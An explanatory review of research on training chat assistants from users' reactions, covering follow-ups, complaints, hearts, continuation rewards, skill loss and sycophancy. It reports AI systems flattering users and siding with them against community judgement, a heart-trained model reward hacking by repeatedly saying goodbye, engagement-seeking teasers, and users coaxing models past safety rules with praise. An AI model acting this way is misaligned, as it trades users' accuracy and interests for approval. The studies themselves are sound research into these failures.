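| Per 100 users | Complete answer | Partial answer with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups | 15 | 50 |
| Refinements | 5 | 10 |
| Score with one point for any reply | 20 | 60 |
| Score with +1 for a follow-up and −1 for a refinement | 10 | 40 |
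| Score with −1 for a refinement only | −5 | −10 |

A developer who rewards follow-ups still chooses the partial answer, while one who penalises only refinements chooses the complete answer, but only because enough users objected to the missing warning. Users who politely accept an offer don't appear to be correcting the answer, so if only four of the 60 had complained, the partial answer would have won on this score too.

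Liu and colleagues labelled the feedback in 109 conversations by hand. Some came from LMSYS, a collection of Chatbot Arena chats in which people were mainly testing models. The rest came from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their conversations. The researchers counted praise as positive feedback and four kinds of message as negative: rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake, correcting one, and asking for something the answer lacked. They did not count a simple continuation as feedback.

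On LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, and on WildChat 30 of 34 did. From the fifth message onwards, all but one message on each site contained feedback. Praise was rare, so the long conversations in this sample were mostly repairs. Some of the classifications are debatable. One of the paper's examples of an unsatisfied user is someone who asks for a label on the y-axis of a plot, but that user might have been happy with the plot and only then thought of the label.

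Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for answering something it should have refused. On LMSYS, many of the users who gave praise were trying to talk a model out of its safety rules and used praise as encouragement. But on WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average, so some of it was probably for good answers to demanding questions. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers whether users were pleased or not, so they don't explain most of the complaints.

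For their larger analysis, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. On the conversations they had fully labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. Any training that relies on such labels therefore starts with many errors.

### Why complaints helped on short questions only

To test whether the content of a complaint is useful, Liu and colleagues took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones. In one version they gave it only the original request, and in the other they also gave it the old answer and the complaint. They trained two small models to imitate the new answers and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which uses harder requests from real users.

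| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna finished below its untrained score of 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns from the complaints may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Alternatively, they suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

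Another of their results supports the second explanation. When a reward model was given only the original LMSYS request, it preferred the answer written with the complaint in view 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. The new answers had moved away from the user's first request and towards her next one. If the treasurer asks for monthly totals and later wants blank rows skipped, this training teaches the model to skip blank rows for the next person who asks for monthly totals, whether or not that person wants it.

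Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, had more success on WildBench by using complaints mainly to identify answers to avoid. They started with 88,920 WildChat conversations labelled with SPUR, the Microsoft method that estimates user satisfaction. About 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction, so complaints provided more than twice as much data. Each round of training has three steps:

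1. Take an answer that a user complained about and mark it as rejected.
2. Have the current model write a new answer, with the complaint in view and an instruction to improve, and mark it as preferred.
3. Train the model on the pair with DPO, then repeat with fresh answers from the updated model.

After two rounds of training on the full set of complaints, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, its win rate rose by nine points, but by only three after adjusting for answer length. Much of the gain may therefore come from longer answers. A rival method that used answers users had liked as its preferred examples lowered the same model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 37.9. Those answers came from 2023 ChatGPT models, so a newer model may have had little to learn from them.

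It isn't clear how much the users' complaints contributed to DRIFT's gains. When Wang, Li and colleagues applied the method to a GPT-4-rated dataset with no user complaints, WildBench scores rose by about the same amount. The method also assumes, without checking, that the new answer is better than the old one. Still, DRIFT has an advantage over rewarding continuation, because it doesn't reward a model for keeping the user talking. If a user asks what the common mistake is, DRIFT ignores the exchange unless she sounds annoyed.

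### Learning from the reply itself

Other methods do without labelled complaints. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) replaces the user's reply with an estimate of what she might have written. The researchers wrote lists of favourable and unfavourable replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!" A language model calculates how likely each reply would be after a given answer:

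Score = average log-probability of favourable replies − average log-probability of unfavourable ones

If the averages are −12 and −15, the answer scores 3. The score was about as accurate as strong reward models on 12 benchmarks, and it doesn't depend on whether a real user writes again. But it is based on a language model's predictions of what people would say, so an error that doesn't affect those predictions won't lower it. The lists cover whether the answer is understandable, follows instructions and is engaging. "This is very interesting" is on the engaging list, so a good teaser might score well.

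*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of users' follow-up messages. Its method takes the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in the original answer, given only the conversation so far. It then compares this with the probability the model assigns to the same token when it is also given the user's next message and an instruction to use that message as a guide.

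Signal for a token = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she asked for YES or NO only. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 0.4 to 0.04 and raises that of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9. The signals are about −2.3 and +0.4, so training discourages the extra words and keeps the "YES", whereas a thumbs-down would have penalised the whole response.

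Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its scores rose by about one to three points on all five of their main tests. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and slightly lowered the model's score on hard maths and coding prompts. Unrelated follow-up messages have little effect. When a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 times 4, the training signal is close to zero for every word of the email. Conversations that end after one answer provide no signal, so the method neither rewards nor penalises the model when a user leaves at that point.

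The method's effect on a teaser would depend on the user's reply. If she asks "what's the common mistake?", a model that sees her question in advance would probably explain the mistake straight away, so training would discourage the teaser. A bare "yes please" adds no information that could improve the answer, and it only makes sense after an offer, so training on it could make the offer more likely.

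### Which meanings the methods can separate

| Method | Interest | Repair | Need the assistant created | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for any reply | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Refinement or follow-up | Positive | Negative | Positive unless she objects | Positive |
| Follow-up likelihood | Positive if it would bring praise | Negative if it would bring a complaint | No category | No category |
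| DRIFT | Ignores it | Negative | Ignores it unless she objects | Ignores it |
| Self-distillation | Usually weak | Negative for the words at fault | Depends on her wording | No separate signal |
| Test for engagement hooks | Doesn't look for it | Doesn't look for it | Detects it in the answer | Doesn't look for it |

Current methods can distinguish repair from the other three fairly well when the user says what went wrong, though less reliably than people who use these methods might assume. To tell interest from a created need, a developer has to examine the end of the assistant's answer as well as the user's reply, and could use a test like *EUDAIMONIA*'s.

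None of the methods labels habit, and learning from one person's replies could strengthen it. Kleine Buening and colleagues also used their method to adapt a model to simulated users with particular tastes. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers over 85% of the time. If the treasurer answers each explanation with "just give me the formula", the same training would teach her assistant to stop explaining. She may want that, but it may also lead her to forget how the formulas work. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. That warning doesn't cover a user who is slowly losing a skill, because she isn't an adversary and her messages would look like ordinary preferences.

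A longer record would help only a little. If she used to ask how formulas work and now asks for finished ones, she may have lost the skill, or she may have learned enough to stop asking. Her request to change March to April would look the same either way. To tell which, a developer would need to know whether she could still make the change without the assistant.

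## Do users' signals register the costs of relying too much?

Researchers can take an assistant away from people and test what they can still do without it. Other researchers have studied how people who keep the assistant feel about help that may have left them worse off. If users react badly to harmful help, even some time later, developers who learn from those reactions have a chance to correct it, but if users don't react, collecting more data won't solve the problem.

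Relying too much on an AI assistant can harm a user in three main ways, and the delay between the signal a developer records and the harm differs for each.

| Cost | In the treasurer's case | When the harm appears |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | She reports totals that leave out March | When somebody checks them, which could take minutes or months |
| Lost skill | She can no longer repair a formula | When she next has to work without the assistant, which may never happen |
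| Deference in personal judgement | She asks the assistant who was right in a quarrel with the club's chair, and adopts its verdict | When the chair reacts or she has second thoughts, which may also never happen |

A developer learns that relying on its assistant harmed a user only if the user notices the harm, traces it to the assistant and reports it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people like the messages an assistant drafted for them, and 3% of them press thumbs-up. The developer gets 30 thumbs-up straight away. Sending the messages later harms all 1,000 people, but only half of them notice, and only half of those blame the assistant. If 3% of the remaining 250 press thumbs-down, the developer gets seven or eight. About 80% of the ratings are then positive, even though every user was harmed.

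### Students who lost the assistant

The most direct evidence on skill comes from a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty maths classes during the autumn term of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The classes differed only in what students could use while practising:

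- Some had their textbook and notes.
- Some had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 model, much like ChatGPT.
- Some had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solution to each problem, a teacher's notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

| What students used for practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
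| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

These figures are the textbook group's averages plus each tool's estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its small effect on exam scores was indistinguishable from zero.

When asked how they had done, students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, although they hadn't. Students probably missed the harm because they couldn't see the exam scores they would have got after practising with a textbook. A long delay can't explain it, since the harm appeared within the same session.

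A developer who chose between the two tools by asking students how much they had learned would probably have picked GPT Tutor, the better tool. But the students' answers wouldn't have shown that GPT Base was worse than a textbook. A developer who measured how often each tool gave students what they asked for might have picked GPT Base, because the most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and GPT Tutor was instructed not to give the answer.

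GPT Base also got many answers wrong. When the researchers asked it that question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice scores. On problems where it never erred, it raised those scores by an estimated 36 points, but on problems where its reasoning was always wrong, students did about nine points worse than those with textbooks. Exam scores depended much less on how well it had handled the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students lost marks on the exam mainly because they had relied on GPT Base too heavily, not because it had taught them mistakes. The wrong answers and the lost skill were therefore largely separate problems, and a more accurate assistant might give fewer wrong answers without reducing the loss of skill.

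Other designs have helped people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, compared help written by ChatGPT with help written by human tutors and with no help. People given ChatGPT's help showed learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people given none. ChatGPT's help also produced larger gains than the tutors' help, but chance could explain that difference. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports on an AI-supported mentoring programme for disadvantaged students. The programme barred the AI from supplying answers and had it ask about strategy and reflection. The study concludes that AI can help students manage their own learning under such rules.

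Using a language model therefore doesn't inevitably cause this harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI improves immediate performance but leaves later unassisted ability flat or reduced, and that the outcome varies a lot with the design of the interaction. The paper argues that nobody can currently tell whether AI is eroding learning across society, because experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill but are small, while usage records cover millions of people but mostly show them using skills they already have.

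The same gap affects programmers who learn a new software library with an assistant, a case that Shen and Tamkin examine in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). The assistant's log would record the code a programmer accepted and the task she finished, but not whether she could find a fault in that code by herself. Lacking that skill might not cause problems until she stops using the assistant or it makes a mistake that only someone with the skill would notice. As with calculators and mental arithmetic, the loss may not matter if the tool is reliable enough.

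### Programmers who misjudged their speed

People can also misjudge an assistant's effect on work they already know how to do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in a randomised trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, with and without AI tools from the first half of 2025. They thought the tools had made them faster, but on average they took longer when using them.

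The programmers lost the time immediately, while they were still working. Like the Turkish students, they had nothing to compare their experience with, because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions. If the company that made the tool had surveyed them, they would have said it saved time. They may still have had good reasons to like it, since editing a draft can feel less tiring than writing from scratch, even if it takes longer.

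The sixteen participants aren't typical users because they know their own code very well, and AI tools have improved considerably since then. METR published a follow-up in February 2026, but it doesn't settle whether newer tools make such programmers faster. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, METR found a much weaker effect among newly recruited programmers, warned that the choice of participants might have biased the result, and called it "very weak evidence".

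The review also describes burdens on people other than the assistant's user. In a 2025 survey by DORA, a research programme on software teams, most programmers felt AI had boosted their work. Records collected by the company Faros AI showed that time spent reviewing code changes had risen steeply. By May 2026, Faros had data on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per programmer and failures per code change had grown several times faster than those gains.

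These records don't show that AI caused the extra bugs, since teams may have changed how they work in other ways. But they point to another reason why a user's signals can fail to reflect a wrong decision. A programmer who accepts faulty code may finish her task and rate the assistant highly, while the colleague who later has to find the fault has no way to rate the suggestion.

### Advice that takes the user's side

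Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is particularly hard for users to recognise in personal advice, because there is usually no objective record of whether they behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both how sycophantic advice affects people's judgement and how much people like it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

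They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases where the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested the effects. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable.

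This table gives the estimated difference that approval made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants reported | Imagined dispute, tone of reply also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, claimed source also varied (801 people) | Their own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
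| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval made people less willing to make amends but more willing to come back, whereas a self-correcting signal would require them to like the replies less when their judgement got worse. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read or heard disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The approving replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effect.

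In the experiment that varied the claimed source, participants who believed an AI had written the advice trusted it less and rated it lower, but it changed their judgement just as much. Participants often described chatbots that expressed approval as objective or fair, and those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

The study had no neutral adviser, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking being told off rather than liking flattery, and ratings of two ordinary assistants would probably differ less. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so the approving chatbot may have been right about some participants. The researchers also asked people whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did.

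The most important limitation for the question of delay is that everyone answered straight after the conversation. Someone who doesn't apologise to her sister may regret it a month later, when the sister stops calling. Cheng and colleagues can't say how many people would change their ratings after a month, or whether they would connect a problem like this with something a chatbot told them.

### Ratings before and after people act

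Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, has records that fill part of this gap. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace her value judgements, or lead her to act against her own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or what she did next.

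For example, a user might ask whether her partner is manipulative. If the assistant says yes without knowing enough, it may distort her beliefs. If it tells her she must leave, its judgement about what matters in a relationship may replace hers. If it writes the message ending the relationship and she sends it unchanged, she may do something she wouldn't have done herself.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Cases that were at least moderate were several times more common and were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. A smaller number of conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened, such as the user saying she had sent the message and regretted it.

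To see how users felt, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential, December sample | Signs that harm had happened, December sample | Thumbs-up rate with potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
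| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 210 | About 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 190 | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | About 1 in 110 | About 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Well below average |

Some users who sent messages that the assistant had drafted came back to complain that the words hadn't been theirs, or to say "you made me do stupid things". Anthropic says a core part of the problem is that people feel differently about such conversations afterwards than they did at the time.

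However, the low ratings are less encouraging than they look, because the classifier identified harm to values and actions partly through expressions of regret, and so largely selected people who were already unhappy. It would miss someone who regretted a message but never reopened the conversation. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly expressed continued belief instead of regret, and they went on rating the conversations favourably. They may never notice the harm, because the conversation has distorted the judgement they would need to recognise it.

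Regret was also too rare to outweigh the earlier approval. In the December sample, only about 2% of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' actions showed signs of having done so. Suppose the share is the same among rated conversations, and the other 98% have a thumbs-up rate two percentage points above average. The regretted conversations would need a rate 98 points below average to cancel that advantage. People with regrets may be more likely to leave a rating, which would give regret more weight, but the overall thumbs-up rate for conversations with moderate or severe potential was still above average.

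Training on the thumbs-down ratings would create another problem, because each rating applied to a whole conversation. If a user returned to complain and the assistant apologised, training might penalise the apology even though the fault lay in a message the assistant had drafted 20 replies earlier.

It is also hard to tell what users were rewarding. Ratings were higher in every subject area, so the pattern isn't just because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They may have pressed thumbs-up because the assistant was kind or wrote well, and might have been just as pleased with an answer that left the decision to them. Also, few users rate conversations, and those who do are unusual.

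The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, so the rise can't be attributed to training on users' ratings. New models came out around that time, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As models improved, users may also have had fewer basic failures to report, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of those rated. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

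### Heavy use and emotional dependence

Users often asked for the help that put their judgement at risk. Sharma and colleagues found that some people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent what the assistant wrote, and came straight back for the next, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. These would rank among the assistant's most successful conversations if success were measured by engagement.

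Return visits look no better as a signal in the most severe cases. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective preferences, a return visit is a considered choice. But some of the people who depended most on Claude kept coming back after saying they meant to manage alone, and worried about reaching their message limit. Severe reliance of this kind appeared in about one in 2,500 conversations. The descriptions come from AI-written summaries, which weren't always faithful to the conversations, so they are better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common each detail is.

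Heavy use can also be a reasonable response to a difficult situation. Most people with moderate or severe reliance had some human support, with gaps that the assistant filled. A minority had strong support, and about a quarter had none they could use. For this last group, a long conversation with the assistant may be better than no support. Sharma and colleagues add that deferring to an adviser isn't harmful in itself, and that in an acute crisis a user's immediate safety should take priority over her independence. A transcript can't show whether these people would have been better off without the assistant.

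Only studies that follow the same people over time can show whether dependence grows. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week randomised trial by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. Its measures included loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot, problematic use and participants' perceptions of the chatbot. A month is long enough for people to form an attachment that no single conversation would reveal, but it is probably too short for their friendships to fade.

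Comparing heavy users with light ones also doesn't establish what causes dependence. If heavy users are more dependent, the chatbot may have made them so, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. To separate these explanations, a study would have to assign people at random to different amounts of use. The trial's researchers note that effects can vary considerably with a person's character and reasons for using a chatbot.

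There is also little evidence that sustained use leaves people better off. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use, and neither found clear long-term benefits for psychological health or well-being. In one, people readily followed an AI system's personal advice. If following such advice neither helps nor harms people, their willingness to follow it is a poor measure of its value.

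### Harm and approval in the same study

Most studies of these costs measure either the harm or what users think of the assistant. The few that measure both rarely use a signal that a developer could train on.

| Study | Harm measured | What users thought | Usable as a training signal? | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Exam scores without AI | How much they had learned | Only through surveys | One class session at a time |
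| METR's 2025 trial | Time taken on each task | How fast they had been | Only through surveys | One task at a time |
| Cheng and colleagues | Certainty of being right, willingness to make amends | Quality, trust, intention to return | Yes for ratings, but actual returns unknown | One conversation |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of distorted beliefs, judgements and actions | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Yes | One conversation, sometimes resumed later |
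| OpenAI and MIT trial | Loneliness, emotional dependence, problematic use | Perceptions of the chatbot | Only through surveys | Four weeks |

None of these studies shows whether harmed users eventually stopped using the assistant. Cheng and colleagues recorded only intentions, Sharma and colleagues looked at separate conversations, and the Turkish students used whichever tool their class received. If harmed users do leave, retention over a year might reveal harm that ratings miss. But a user who has lost a skill has more reason to stay, so retention would be a better signal of harm from wrong decisions than of lost skill.

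No one in these studies trained an assistant on the signal, either. The closest test is another experiment by Sharma and colleagues, which used a preference model (a reward model trained on preferences). They wrote 360 artificial conversations likely to draw out disempowering replies and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 replies to each. They then had the preference model choose the best reply from larger and larger sets. If it favoured disempowering replies, their share among its choices would rise as the sets grew.

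The share of disempowering replies stayed roughly the same. Users' ratings had favoured such replies, whereas the preference model selected neither for nor against them, even though the sets contained better ones. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so one trained only on thumbs ratings might have behaved differently. The system used to identify disempowering replies was also inconsistent, and sometimes classified replies differently when there was no apparent difference between them. Choosing among 32 replies is also a much milder form of optimisation than training, which can make a model produce replies it would almost never have written before.

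## What happens when a chat model is trained on users' reactions and continued use?

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a chat model on the heart reactions that users give the Meta AI chatbot's replies, then tested the results on live traffic. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. Users mostly give hearts in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing, often as a friendly way to end the conversation.

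Meta chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more closely linked to retention. After controlling for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, the researchers found that users whose share of hearted replies that day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This doesn't show that earning more hearts would make users stay, since people who like a chatbot may both give hearts and stay.

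### A reward for hearts

The reward model was trained on a million conversations, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also had a correlation of 0.95 with their actual heart rates. The model predicted hearts well, but it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart.

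Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score, both based on paid annotators' judgements. They differed only in the weight on the predicted chance of a heart reaction. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
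|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the reply from the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time. Against the version with the smaller heart weight, they would prefer it about 52% of the time. If the scores are on that scale, the loss is modest.

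Users would have noticed the change in tone most. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. The version with the largest heart weight also showed reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and did so again after each further message. The version with the smaller heart weight didn't repeat its goodbyes, but in one example it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day.

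The goodbyes themselves probably earned very few hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Per 100,000 replies, the most heavily trained version produced about 2,080 more goodbyes and earned 28 more hearts than the version trained without hearts. If each extra goodbye doubled a reply's chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, together they would account for about two of the 28. The warmer tone presumably accounts for much of the rest. Banning the word "bye" would therefore remove the most obvious change but leave most of the effect in place.

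Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often. They learned to wind conversations up because people tend to give hearts at the end, whereas companies usually worry that optimising on user feedback will make a chatbot keep people talking. The direction of the distortion depends on which signal the developer rewards. An assistant trained on hearts might give the treasurer her formula with a word of praise and a farewell, while one rewarded for further messages might offer to write the next formula.

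### A reward for continuing

Chai Research, which runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, had already tried the opposite signal. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used people's behaviour to lengthen their conversations. Chai trained a small reward model on this behaviour, had the chatbot draft four replies to each message, and sent the one with the highest score, without retraining the chatbot itself.

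Chai labelled each reply by counting how many messages the user sent after it. With a threshold of two messages, the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation count as engaging and the last two as not engaging. A conversation's last replies are therefore labelled not engaging even if the user left because she got what she came for. Chai also tried labelling a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to have it rewritten.

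Reward models trained on 12 million examples made conversations 51% longer with continuation labels and 21% longer with rewrite labels, compared with using no reward model. The largest increase in any test was 70%. Chai then followed groups of new users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a rewrite | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
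| The user doesn't ask for a rewrite | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The month-long test doesn't support Irvine and colleagues' account that the 70% increase in conversation length led to the increase of more than 30% in retention. The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention, while the one that avoided rewrites retained twice as many additional users and hardly lengthened their conversations. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap between the last two rows could be.

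A user who asks for a rewrite is objecting to a particular reply, like a user who types "no, that column is text". Chai's star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking top ratings. About 84% of ratings were four stars, the maximum. A reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, but one trained to predict at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%.

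Chai's only measures of reply quality were the rewrites and stars. It treated longer conversations and returning users as evidence that people were enjoying themselves. Conversation length also depended on things other than what the chatbot wrote. When Chai added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter. The paper is an unpolished company preprint, with a few results still marked "X", and its chatbot is long out of date. But it provides rare evidence from real users on how two behavioural signals from the same product can lead to different results.

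### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta later used users' behaviour more cautiously in a similar product, which lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. The stated aim was engagement. Meta measured its breadth as the share of days on which the average user took part, and its depth as total activity, such as messages sent, among people who took part at all.

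The main reward came from annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. Behavioural signals supplied additional scores. One, p(continue), estimates the probability that the user will write again within ten minutes. After each round of training, the team measured how often a reward model preferred the new model's replies to the previous model's, then ran a week-long A/B test.

The table shows the eight public versions. Each win rate is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the new version higher. The first win rate is for prompts from real users, and the second is for prompts from Meta's internal testers.

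| Version | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
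| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' prompts, but its users were no more likely to take part and sent fewer messages. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Training had pushed the model towards replies unlike those the reward model had learned from, so the reward model's scores were no longer reliable. The fall in messages is only just distinguishable from zero, but even no change would have been a poor result for a version that the reward model scored so highly.

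Meta concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, but its own figures give little support to that exact limit. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and produced the two largest gains in breadth. Version 12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, since no other version's gap exceeded 11 points. Nie and colleagues also treat such a gap as a warning sign. The gap looks more informative than the limit, although one failure is too few to establish either rule.

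Meta could detect this failure because it measured engagement separately from the reward it was training on. It had no comparable check on engagement itself, so a version that kept people talking by making them anxious or dependent would have counted as a success in the A/B test.

Some of the growth came from pictures rather than better conversation. In version 9, letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. In version 10, the model began to add pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main source of that version's gain. Unrequested pictures may make a chat more enjoyable, but they may also attract users without improving the conversation.

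### Why Meta stopped short of training directly on behaviour

Nie and colleagues found that scores for continuing and for thumbs-up generally agreed with the annotators' preferences. They nevertheless judged models of user signals unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

- Delayed feedback: users seldom press thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question, but may do so after the final answer. A reward model trained on thumbs-up therefore favours a long answer over a useful question.
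- Endings: users often press thumbs-up as a conversation closes, when people exchange thanks and good wishes. The reward model learns to favour flattery, a problem that Nie and colleagues compare with the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
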